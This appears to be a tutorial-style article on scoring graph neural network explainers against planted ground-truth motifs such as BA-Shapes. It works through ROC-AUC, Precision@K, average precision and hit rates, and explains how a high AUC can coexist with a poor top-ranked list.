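# Scoring graph explanations against a known answer: ROC-AUC, Precision@K and what they leave out

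## What does it mean to check an explanation against a known answer?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph and predicts a label for one node or for the whole graph. Banks use them to look for fraud in payment networks, and chemists use them to predict which molecules are harmful. A GNN's output doesn't include a reason for the label. An explainer is a method that takes a trained GNN and one input and returns the nodes or edges that mattered for the prediction, often with a number for each.

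For most real data, nobody knows the right explanation. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, calls this the deepest difficulty in explaining GNNs. To work around it, researchers build test problems in which they decide beforehand which part of the graph determines the label. They train a GNN on the problem, run the explainer, and score how well it identifies that part. The usual scores are the area under the ROC curve and the precision among the top-ranked items, both borrowed from the evaluation of ordinary classifiers.

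### Graphs, labels and messages

A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. Nodes can also have features, which are lists of numbers that encode properties such as an atom's element. In node classification, the model predicts a label for a single node, such as the sport a member of a social network will take up. In graph classification, it predicts one label for the entire graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria.

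GNNs make these predictions by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of it into three steps. The network computes a message between each pair of neighbouring nodes from the vectors that the two nodes currently hold. Each node then combines the messages from its neighbours into one vector, for instance by adding them up. Finally the network computes the node's new vector from this combined message and the node's old vector. Leaving out edge types, for node $i$ at layer $l$ this is

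$$m_{ij}^l = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}), \qquad M_i^l = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^l : j \in N(i)\}), \qquad h_i^l = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^l, h_i^{l-1}),$$

where $h_i^l$ is the node's vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The starting vector is just the node's features. After the last layer, a node classifier turns each node's vector into class probabilities. A graph classifier first pools all the node vectors into one, by a mean, maximum or sum, and classifies that.

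Each GNN layer moves information across one edge, so a GNN with $L$ layers predicts a node's label from the part of the graph within $L$ steps of that node, called its receptive field. Nothing outside the receptive field can affect the prediction, so a correct explanation can include only parts of the graph inside it. This leaves the explainer much less to search. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, a node's receptive field held fewer than 100 nodes. For graph classification, the explainer must consider the whole graph, because the pooling step combines information from every node.

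### What an explainer returns

*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) formally defines the task as finding a subgraph $G^*$ of an input graph $G$ that explains a trained model $f$'s prediction on $G$. The paper describes $G^*$ by a mask, a table of zeros and ones that keeps some edges of $G$ and deletes the rest.

Many explainers return an attribution score for each edge, typically between 0 and 1, rather than a hard subgraph. Turning these scores into a subgraph requires a cut-off. On synthetic data, Ying and colleagues chose a subgraph the same size as the right answer. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) object in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* that this leaks the answer into the test, since a user with real data would not know the size.

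Other explainers score only nodes. To compare both kinds, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2023) gives each node the average score of the edges that touch it. This conversion loses information. A node with one edge scored 1 and three edges scored 0 gets 0.25, and so does a node with four edges each scored 0.25.

GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, is one of two explainers that recur throughout this literature. It explains one prediction at a time. It puts an adjustable weight on every edge in the receptive field and tunes the weights by gradient descent, so that the GNN still makes its original prediction when it runs on the weighted graph. Penalties keep the total weight small and push each weight towards 0 or 1. In information-theoretic terms, the method looks for the subgraph $G_S$ with the highest mutual information with the prediction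 $Y$. Since the trained GNN does not change, this amounts to minimising $H(Y \mid G = G_S)$, the uncertainty left in the prediction when the GNN is given only the subgraph.

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. It has nearly the same objective as GNNExplainer, but it trains one small neural network for all inputs instead of tuning separate weights for every prediction. The network computes an edge's score from the vectors the GNN has assigned to the edge's two endpoints and, for node classification, the vector of the node being explained. It can score the edges of a new graph without retraining, and Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer.

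Gradient methods, which are older and simpler, take the derivative of the model's output or loss with respect to each node feature or edge and use its size as the attribution. A self-explainable GNN selects a subgraph and then predicts from it, so no separate explainer is needed.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both search for edges that preserve the GNN's output. Their objectives contain no term for the right answer. The tests below measure whether the edges they find are also the ones a person would point to.

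### The planted house

The best-known test problem is BA-Shapes, built by Ying and colleagues. They start with a random graph of 300 nodes generated by the Barabási–Albert (BA) procedure, in which new nodes link preferentially to nodes that already have many links. They then attach 80 copies of a five-node subgraph to randomly selected nodes of this base graph. The subgraph is shaped like a house, a square with a triangle on top, with one node at the peak of the roof, two where the roof meets the walls, and two at the bottom. A subgraph that determines the label is called a motif. Finally, they add random edges across the whole graph as noise, one for every ten nodes if the $N$ in their recipe is the number of nodes.

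The resulting graph has 700 nodes, 400 of them in houses. Each node's label depends on its position. Base nodes form one class, and the top, middle and bottom nodes of the houses form three more. The nodes have no informative features, so the GNN can only use the graph's structure to predict their labels.

When the node under explanation belongs to a house, the declared answer, or ground-truth explanation, is the six edges of that house, four in the square and two in the roof. The answer is the same whether the node is at the top, middle or bottom of the house. Every other edge counts as wrong, including the edge that connects the house to the base graph.

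Luo and colleagues trained a GNN with three layers on this problem, which is just enough for every edge of the house to be able to affect the prediction at each of its nodes. The edge farthest from the node at the peak of the roof is the floor. Information can cross the floor in the first layer, a wall in the second, and an edge of the roof in the third to reach the peak. With two layers, the floor could not have influenced the prediction at the peak, and the declared answer would have contained an edge that no faithful explanation could include.

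Other benchmarks follow the same recipe. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids instead. BA-2motifs is a graph classification problem in which each random graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, and the label records which. Researchers have also applied the idea to real molecules. MUTAG is a collection of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Luo and colleagues declared two chemical groups, NO₂ and NH₂, to be the motifs of the mutagenic molecules, so the known answer comes from chemical knowledge rather than from how the graphs were built. They scored the explainers only on mutagenic molecules because the non-mutagenic ones have no motif to find.

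### Explanation as a classification problem

When the known answer is a set of edges, scoring an explainer is like scoring a binary classifier. In 2019, Ying and colleagues treated each edge as an item to classify, labelled by whether it belongs to the ground-truth explanation, with the explainer's importance weight serving as the classifier's confidence. Luo and colleagues kept this set-up in 2020, with motif edges as positives and all other edges as negatives, and chose the area under the ROC curve as their metric.

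Suppose the receptive field of a roof node contains 60 edges. The explainer gives each edge a score, and the construction of the dataset determines which six edges belong to the house. Attribution AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen house edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the house. Precision@K is the share of the K highest-scoring edges that belong to the house. The explainer never trains on the known answer, which is used only to evaluate its scores afterwards.

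An answer key lets researchers score explanations, which they previously judged mostly by looking at pictures of them. Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average in "explanation accuracy", and Luo and colleagues claimed a relative gain in AUC of up to 24.7% over GNNExplainer on graph classification. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) still uses this approach, comparing a new kind of model with older explainers by AUC on two synthetic problems. The new model scores 0.99 and 1.00, against 0.94 and 0.72 for GNNExplainer applied to a standard GNN.

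Explanation accuracy is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the GNN itself. Luo and colleagues report that their GNN labels 97% of the test nodes in BA-Shapes correctly. This is classification accuracy, which compares the GNN's predicted labels with the true labels. Explanation accuracy compares the edges an explainer highlights with the edges of the house, so it depends on both the GNN and the explainer.

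### The designer's reason and the model's reason

An explainer that scores well on BA-Shapes has found the house. The node has its label because of the house, since Ying and colleagues assigned the labels that way, but the trained GNN may predict that label for a different reason.

The standard terms for the two kinds of success come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning). An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because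 the judge would come to believe something false about the model.

The motif score on BA-Shapes counts as a measure of plausibility, even though no human judge looks at the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human-provided gold labels to evaluate faithfulness, because such labels carry people's prior ideas of what the model *should* do. The house is such a label, because its designers wrote it down before anyone had trained a GNN on the dataset. Longa and colleagues accordingly define plausibility as the AUC between an explainer's scores and the ground-truth explanation, and they measure agreement with the GNN's behaviour separately. The paper on graph additive models also separates the two. It reports the AUC against the planted pattern as plausibility, and its proof of faithfulness is that the node contributions add up exactly to the model's output.

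Papers use "faithfulness" in different senses, so readers have to check which one a paper means. For example, *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) uses motifs to evaluate what it calls "ground-truth faithfulness", which is plausibility in the terms used above.

Most people who ask for an explanation want the model's reason. Someone debugging a fraud detector needs to know what the detector responds to, even if it is irrelevant to fraud. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating graph explainers, argues that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour and not an outside oracle. Other users want to understand the phenomenon in the data. An evaluation framework called GraphFramEx separates them from users who want to understand the model, and *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power-grid data, follows this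 framework and focuses on the phenomenon. Similarly, a chemist may want to learn which group of atoms makes a molecule mutagenic, and the designer's reason is closer to what she needs than the model's.

Let $D$ be the edges that the designer declared, $U$ the edges that the trained GNN uses, and $E$ the edges that the explainer highlights. The motif score compares $E$ with $D$, whereas faithfulness is how well $E$ agrees with $U$. A motif score can stand in for faithfulness only if $U$ and $D$ are the same, that is, if the GNN has learned to use the motif.

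Longa and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the ground truth as a concept "that an accurate GNN is expected to have learned", and they run the explainers only on inputs that the GNN classifies correctly. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) warn that a trained GNN may rely on an entirely different rationale from the declared one, in which case they consider it incorrect to evaluate an explanation against the declared one. The equality of $U$ and $D$ is therefore an assumption that needs testing for each trained model.

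Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can directly observe $U$, what the network uses. The dataset provides $D$ and the explainer outputs $E$, but $U$ has to be inferred from how the network behaves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the same problem for language models. Researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

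## How are ROC-AUC and Precision@K computed for nodes, edges and subgraphs?

Researchers compare an explainer's edge scores with the designers' answer $D$ by sorting the edges by score and checking where the members of $D$ rank. The measures summarise these ranks differently, so the same ordering can score well on one and only moderately on another.

In this example, a receptive field has ten edges, three of them in the motif, and an explainer ranks the motif edges 1, 3 and 6. The table shows what the explanation would contain if it stopped at each rank.

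| Rank | In the motif? | Precision so far | Share of motif edges included | Share of other edges included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 2 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 5 | no | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 6 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 7 | no | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 8 | no | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 9 | no | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
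| 10 | no | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The last two columns have standard names. Pick a threshold $t$ and let the explanation consist of every edge that scores at least $t$. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of motif edges that pass the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other edges that pass it. With $n$ edges in total, $d$ of them in the motif, and $s_i$ for the score of edge $i$,

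$$\mathrm{TPR}(t) = \frac{|\{i \in D : s_i \ge t\}|}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t) = \frac{|\{j \notin D : s_j \ge t\}|}{n-d}.$$

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. In the example, each motif edge raises the curve by 1/3, and each other edge moves it 1/7 to the right. The curve therefore has height 1/3 for the first seventh of its width, 2/3 for the next two sevenths, and 1 for the remaining four. The area under the curve is $(1/3 + 2 \cdot 2/3 + 4)/7 = 17/21$, or 0.81.

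Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair a motif edge with another edge. The motif edge at rank 1 outscores all seven others, the one at rank 3 outscores six, and the one at rank 6 outscores four, which makes 17 correctly ordered pairs out of 21. In general,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{d(n-d)} \sum_{i \in D} \sum_{j \notin D} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right).$$

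This is the attribution AUC, with tied pairs counting half. A perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the graph or the motif.

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the motif edges rank near the bottom. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, measured a mean AUC of 0.101 for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, so a motif edge outscored a non-motif edge in only about one pair in ten. PGExplainer separated the motifs from the rest of the graph quite well but ranked them in the wrong order, and reversing its scores would have given a mean AUC of 0.899.

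### Precision and recall at a cut-off

Precision@K evaluates only the K highest-scoring edges, because a person reading an explanation looks at only a handful of edges. If $h_K$ of those K edges are motif edges, Precision@K is $h_K/K$. In the example, Precision@3 is 2/3, or 0.67, and Precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.40. Precision@5 could never exceed 0.60 here, because there are only three motif edges.

Recall@K divides the same count by the size of the motif, giving $h_K/d$. When $K$ equals $d$, the two fractions have the same denominator, so precision and recall are equal.

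F1 and Jaccard overlap both fall when an explanation misses a motif edge or includes a wrong one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Jaccard overlap is the number of edges that the explanation and the motif share, divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The table gives each score for the example, with the average over random orderings in brackets.

| Score | Formula | K = 3 | K = 5 | Average for random scores |
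|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@K | $h_K/K$ | 0.67 (0.30) | 0.40 (0.30) | $d/n$ |
| Recall@K | $h_K/d$ | 0.67 (0.30) | 0.67 (0.50) | $K/n$ |
| F1 | $2h_K/(K+d)$ | 0.67 (0.30) | 0.50 (0.38) | $2Kd/(n(K+d))$ |
| Jaccard | $h_K/(K+d-h_K)$ | 0.50 (0.20) | 0.33 (0.25) | no simple formula |

F1 and Jaccard always rank two explanations of the same input the same way, since Jaccard equals F1/(2 − F1). Jaccard is lower than F1 unless the match is perfect or there is no overlap.

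*Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) scored GNN explanations by precision among the top-ranked items. It argued that this suits real applications, which display only a few of the most important nodes and edges. For edges, the paper lowered the threshold until the selected subgraph had at least as many nodes as the motif, then reported the share of the subgraph's edges that were motif edges. Because the cut-off depends on the number of nodes, the subgraph can have a different number of edges from the motif, so precision and recall can differ. On a noisy version of BA-Shapes, the paper's method, GISST, had a precision of 0.708 and a recall of 0.288.

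For node features, they used a plain top-K cut. Each node had 50 features, 40 of them informative about its label, and they took the top 40. Because K equals the number of right answers, their precision and recall tables for features are identical. Forty features drawn at random would have a precision of 0.80 on average, and the worst possible choice, which includes all ten uninformative features, would still have 30/40, or 0.75. GISST scored exactly this minimum on two of the four datasets. Its average of 0.825 was the best of the methods compared, but only slightly above chance.

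Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, applied the top-K cut to nodes. The house has five nodes, so they took the five highest-scoring nodes from a receptive field with about 100 other nodes. Random scores would give a precision of about 0.05, which leaves far more room to tell explainers apart than the feature test does.

Funke and colleagues also explain why accuracy, the share of nodes that the explanation correctly includes or leaves out, is a poor substitute. An explanation that selects nothing gets the 100 other nodes right and only the five house nodes wrong, for an accuracy of 95%. Lin and colleagues' results show the same problem with edges. On their noisy BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer had an accuracy of 0.971 but a precision of 0.324.

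### Average precision

Precision@K depends on K. Average precision (AP) avoids the choice by taking the precision at the rank of each motif edge and averaging:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i \in D} \mathrm{Precision@}r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of edge $i$. In the example the three values are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so AP is 0.72. Mistakes near the top of the list cost more than mistakes further down, because a wrong edge at rank 1 lowers the precision at every motif edge after it.

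People often give the random baseline of AP as $d/n$, the share of motif edges. That is close for long lists and wrong for short ones. The exact average over random orderings is

$$\frac{d-1}{n-1} + \frac{H_n}{n}\cdot\frac{n-d}{n-1}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

For three motif edges among ten, this is 0.45, well above 0.30, so the 0.72 is less impressive than it first looks. For a six-edge house in a receptive field of 60 edges, the exact value is 0.16 and the approximation is 0.10.

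### Scoring a subgraph that has no ranking

Some explainers return a subgraph without ranking its edges. Precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard can still be computed directly because they need only a set of edges. A full ROC curve needs a ranking, so an unranked subgraph gives only one point on it, with one TPR and one FPR.

Software will still return an area if it receives a score of 1 for every edge in the subgraph and 0 for every edge outside. It draws one straight line from the corner (0, 0) to the point and another from the point to (1, 1), and the area below them is

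$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{2}.$$

Counting pairs gives the same AUC, because a pair of edges on the same side of the cut is tied and counts as half. If the explainer in the example returned only its top three edges as a subgraph, its AUC would be 0.76. With the top five, it would be 0.62. No cut of this list reaches the full ranking's 0.81, so discarding the order of the edges can by itself lower an explainer's AUC.

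SubgraphX is an explainer that searches through subgraphs, returns the best one it finds, and gives every edge in it the same importance. Spinelli and colleagues nevertheless compared it by AUC with explainers that rank edges, and on BA-Shapes it scored 0.548 against 0.997 for PGExplainer. A perfect subgraph would still have scored 1, so the lack of a ranking can't explain most of that gap. By the formula above, 0.548 means SubgraphX's TPR exceeded its FPR by only about 0.10.

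Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, say they compute AUC by comparing binary edge masks with the ground truth, and they make every explanation the same size as the true one. Some of their results don't fit this description, such as PGExplainer's AUC of 0.002 on a dataset whose graphs contain houses or grids. A subgraph that misses the motif completely has an AUC of (1 − FPR)/2, which is near zero only if the subgraph covers almost every edge outside the motif. A subgraph of the motif's size normally can't do that. They probably scored PGExplainer on its soft edge weights. If so, one column of their table mixes AUCs of rankings with AUCs of binary masks.

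When a graph contains several motifs, none of these scores measures whether the explainer has told them apart. Two separate nitro groups can contain the same nodes as a single group that covers both. For this case, Bui and colleagues use adjusted mutual information, a score from the evaluation of clustering algorithms. It treats the explanation and the known answer as two groupings of the nodes and measures how much information one gives about the other, corrected so that random groupings score about zero. On graphs labelled by whether they contain both a house and a grid, the gradient-based explainer GradCAM had an AUC of 0.994 and an adjusted mutual information of 0.825, so it ranked the motif edges almost perfectly but separated the two motifs less well. Bui and colleagues counted each connected piece of a baseline's explanation as one motif, so a single stray edge between two motifs would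 merge them.

### Which items and which values to score

A researcher using AUC or Precision@K must also choose what to rank. Spinelli and colleagues rank edges. *SEEN* (Cho, Oh and Jeon, 2021) ranks nodes and counts a node as correct if it belongs to the motif. The choice can affect the score. For example, an explanation that goes up one wall of the house, over the roof and down the other wall includes all five nodes but only four of the six edges, so its recall is 1.00 for nodes and 0.67 for edges.

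Converting edge scores to node scores requires another choice, which is how to combine the scores of a node's edges. Longa and colleagues average them. Funke and colleagues give half of each edge's score to each endpoint and sum the halves. Under the second rule, a node with ten edges at 0.2 gets 1.0 and ranks above a node with two edges at 0.9, which gets 0.9. Averaging gives the first node 0.2 and the second 0.9, which reverses the order. Barabási–Albert graphs contain some nodes with many edges, and summing can rank these above the nodes of the house.

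Some explainers return negative scores for parts of the graph that count against the predicted class. Researchers can rank edges by signed value, which puts those with negative scores at the bottom, or by absolute value, which may put them at the top. If the edge at rank 10 in the example scored −2 and all the others scored between 0 and 1, taking absolute values would move it to rank 1 and push the motif edges down to ranks 2, 4 and 7. AUC would fall from 0.81 to 0.67 and Precision@3 from 0.67 to 0.33.

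Cho and colleagues take absolute values of their gradient-based scores. Bui and colleagues built their explainer to find negative motifs too, but switched that part off when comparing it with the ground truth, because the ground truth includes only evidence for the label. In one example, they inserted a five-node ring into a graph that the GNN classified as containing a grid, and their explainer identified the ring as evidence against that class. Ranking by absolute value could place the ring's edges near the top, and they would all be counted as wrong.

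If every edge has the same score, all pairs are tied and AUC is exactly 0.5. Precision@K has no built-in rule for ties, so its value depends on which K edges the sorting routine puts first. A routine that keeps tied edges in file order could return all the motif edges or none of them, depending on when the dataset's generator wrote them. Averaging Precision@K over random orderings of the tied edges removes this dependence on file order.

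The last choice is which edges count as wrong answers. Lin and colleagues take them only from the receptive field, but they could also come from the whole graph. Suppose the example's graph had 90 more edges outside the receptive field, all with a score of zero and below the ten original edges. Each motif edge would outscore all 90. In this extreme case, the large number of easy negatives would raise AUC from 17/21 to 287/291, or 0.99, even though the order of the ten original edges hadn't changed. Precision@3 and AP would not change.

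### Which predictions to explain and how to average them

A benchmark score is an average over many explanations, and papers differ in which ones they include. According to Cho and colleagues, Ying and colleagues' original protocol explained one node per motif, in the same position each time. Cho and colleagues explained every node of every motif, and some positions are harder than others. If a test leaves out the peak of the roof, its score doesn't measure whether the explainer can trace the three-layer route from the floor. Bui and colleagues drop every graph that the GNN misclassifies, so their scores cover only correctly classified graphs.

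An AUC for a set of graphs can be either the mean of the AUCs for each graph or a single AUC computed after pooling the edges of all graphs into one list. The two methods can give different results. For example, two graphs might each have one motif edge and one other edge. In the first graph the motif edge scores 0.9 and the other edge 0.8, and in the second they score 0.3 and 0.2. Each graph has an AUC of 1, so the mean is also 1. In the pooled list, the motif edge at 0.3 ranks below the non-motif edge at 0.8, so one of the four pairs of motif and non-motif edges is in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75.

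Pooling can also raise the AUC. Suppose one graph has three motif edges scored 0.8 and one other edge scored 0.9, while a second graph has one motif edge scored 0.1 and three other edges scored 0.2. Each graph has an AUC of 0 on its own. When the edges are pooled, the AUC is 0.56, because the graph with more motif edges happens to have higher scores throughout, so nine of the sixteen pairs of a motif edge and a non-motif edge are ranked correctly.

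A pooled AUC therefore measures both the order within each graph and whether scores are comparable between graphs. Comparability matters to someone who wants to apply one threshold to every prediction, but it doesn't affect whether a single explanation ranks its edges correctly. GNNExplainer tunes its weights separately for each prediction, so its scores need not be comparable. The per-graph mean leaves out graphs with no motif edges, because AUC is undefined for them. Under the answer key that Luo and colleagues declared, this excludes most non-mutagenic molecules. In a pooled list, the edges of those graphs could still count as negatives.

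The standard deviations that papers report with average scores can also measure different things. Spinelli and colleagues repeated the explanation step ten times with different random seeds, and GNNExplainer's standard deviation was at most 0.019 on any dataset with ordinary training. Cho and colleagues explained ten separately trained GNNs. For a simple gradient method on Tree-Grid, their mean AUC was 0.814 and the standard deviation 0.112. Computing a gradient is deterministic, so that spread comes from differences between the trained networks. A small standard deviation across explainer seeds is therefore not evidence of how well the explainer would do on another GNN with the same architecture and data.

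### Hit rates and shares of attribution

Hit rates resemble Precision@K but are much easier to score well on when K is greater than 1. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) used hit rates to test explainers before applying the explainers to breast cancer data. The top-1 hit rate is the share of graphs in which the highest-scoring node belongs to the true set, which equals mean Precision@1. The top-5 hit rate is the share of graphs in which *at least one* true node appears among the top five. The ten-edge example would count as a full top-5 hit, although its Precision@5 is 0.40.

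For random scores, the chance of a top-K hit is

$$1 - \binom{n-d}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}.$$

In the ten-edge example, this probability is 0.92 for K = 5. The test graphs of Higgins and colleagues were about as small. In their "pathway" test, five of twelve nodes determined the label, and random scores would achieve a top-5 hit in 97% of graphs. Saliency, a plain gradient method, reached 90%. The difference is only one or two of the 20 test graphs, but a score of 0.9, which sounds strong, is no better than chance here. The top-1 hit rate is more informative, at 0.70 for saliency and 0.42 for random scores.

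Higgins and colleagues also measured how much of the total attribution falls on the true nodes. They computed this share once with absolute values and once with positive values only:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in D} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_{i \in D} \max(s_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(s_i, 0)}.$$

An explainer that gives every node the same positive score gets $d/n$ on both. Unlike AUC, Precision@K and hit rates, these shares depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. For example, squaring positive scores keeps their order but shifts attribution towards the top-ranked nodes.

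The two kinds of measure can rank explainers in opposite orders. In the study's "needle" test, the value of one of eight nodes determined the label. Saliency put that node first in every test graph but gave it only 27% of the total attribution. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, put the node first in only 70% of graphs but gave it 65% of the attribution on average. GNNExplainer put it first in 90% of graphs but gave it 17% of the attribution, not far above the 12.5% that equal scores would give. On this evidence, saliency is the best of the three for finding the most important node, but its scores are badly misleading if read as proportions of responsibility.

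The share of attribution on the true nodes also depends on whether negative values are counted. In the pathway test, Integrated Gradients placed 73% of its absolute attribution and 90% of its positive attribution on those nodes. Much of the attribution on the wrong nodes was therefore negative, and the positive share leaves it out.

On the cancer data, Higgins and colleagues trained a GNN to tell tumour samples from normal tissue, using gene activity on a network of interacting proteins. They took a known cancer gene and its direct neighbours as the correct answer. For MYC, this set had 2,024 genes. Integrated Gradients gave genes in the set on average 11.2 times as much attribution as genes outside it, and 24 of its 50 top-ranked genes were in the set (a Precision@50 of 0.48), compared with about five expected by chance. However, its AUC was 0.26. These numbers are compatible because a small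 group of MYC's neighbours received very large attributions, which raised the mean, while most of the others ranked below most genes outside the set. The AUC weights all 2,024 genes equally, so the small group at the top barely affects it.

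## Why can a high AUC go with a poor list of top-ranked edges?

AUC compares every motif edge with every edge outside the motif, but a person reading an explanation looks only at the few top-ranked edges. In a large graph, most of the comparisons involve edges that nobody would look at. An explainer can get nearly all of these comparisons right, and so have a high AUC, even if few of its top-ranked edges belong to the motif.

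### Six edges among a thousand

Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges and six of them form the house. An explainer ranks 20 wrong edges first, the six house edges next, at ranks 21 to 26, and the remaining 974 last. Each house edge outscores 974 of the 994 wrong edges, so AUC is 974/994, or 0.98. Precision@6 is 0. AP is the mean of 1/21, 2/22, 3/23, 4/24, 5/25 and 6/26, which is 0.14. This ranking is better than random scores, which would give an AP of about 0.01, but a user who looks at the top 20 edges sees no part of the house.

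Adding 9,000 irrelevant edges that all score below the original 1,000 raises AUC to 9,974/9,994, or 0.998, but does not change Precision@6, AP or the list the user sees.

AUC rose here because the new edges were easy to rank below the house, and their number alone would not have raised it. If the 9,000 new edges had the same mix of scores as the original wrong edges, about 2% of them would rank above the house, bringing the total number of wrong edges above it to about 201. AUC would stay at 0.98, but AP would fall to 0.02.

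The average number of wrong edges ranked above a motif edge is $(1-\mathrm{AUC})(n-d)$, where $n$ is the number of edges and $d$ the number in the motif. For a six-edge house and an AUC of 0.98, this gives about one wrong edge in a receptive field of 60 edges, 20 in a graph of 1,000 and 200 in a graph of 10,000. An AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how many edges the explainer had to rank.

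A high AUC does guarantee a decent list when the receptive field is small. If $m$ motif edges fall outside the top $d$ ranks, then $m$ wrong edges are in the top $d$, and each outranks all $m$ missing motif edges, which makes at least $m^2$ wrongly ordered pairs. With 60 edges and an AUC of 0.98, only about six of the 324 pairs are in the wrong order, so at most two house edges can be missing from the top six. In the 1,000-edge example, 120 pairs are in the wrong order, far more than the 36 needed to keep all six house edges out of the top six.

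*Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) makes a similar distinction for predicting new edges in a network. It reports that an AUC of 0.99 goes with precision near 1 when there are 2 to 20 negatives for every positive. In a network with millions of nodes, the same AUC can go with very low precision. The house has nine negatives per positive in a 60-edge receptive field and 166 among 1,000 edges. In work on transformers, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports a high median AUC, 0.946, alongside a median precision of only 0.534.

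### How large is the gap in practice?

In 2021, Himmelhuber and colleagues measured the gap for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, using a plain three-layer GNN. They computed ROC-AUC, recall among the top 6 and top 20 edges, and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which AP estimates. They call the middle nodes of the house, where the roof meets the walls, "shoulder" nodes.

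| Node explained | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder of house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Ring (Tree-Cycles) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC differ in how they rank the explanations, as well as in their general level. The explanations for shoulder nodes tie for best by ROC-AUC but are the worst of the four by PR-AUC. Someone using ROC-AUC to find out which part of the house gives GNNExplainer the most trouble would have picked the bottom nodes instead of the shoulders.

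The gap is smaller for the ring, probably because its receptive field is small. Few edges outside the ring lie within three steps of a ring node in a binary tree, so each misplaced edge lowers ROC-AUC more. A random ordering would also have a higher PR-AUC on the ring than on BA-Shapes, so the ring's 0.55 is less impressive than the 0.56 for the bottom of the house.

The paper's description of recall mistakenly uses "false negatives" for edges that the explainer selected but that lie outside the ground truth. Those are normally called false positives, and a false negative is a motif edge that the explainer left out. With the paper's definition, the formula for recall would give precision. The table must still report ordinary recall, because it gives 0.98, and a list of 20 edges containing a six-edge house has a precision of at most 0.30.

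Himmelhuber and colleagues took their argument about imbalance from *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). In that paper's simulations, two classifiers had the same ROC-AUC of 0.8, although one ranked many more positives at the top. One point on the other classifier's ROC curve corresponded to 500 true positives and 160 false positives on balanced data. When negatives were ten times as common, the same point corresponded to 500 true positives and 1,600 false positives, so precision fell from about 75% to 25%.

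Saito and Rehmsmeier also found that the program with the best ROC-AUC can differ from the one with the best PR-AUC on real data. They tested programs that search a worm genome for a class of small RNA genes, with 111 positives among more than 13,000 candidates. RNAmicro had the best ROC-AUC, at 0.886, but a PR-AUC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a ROC-AUC of 0.772 and the best PR-AUC, at 0.106.

### The trouble with choosing K

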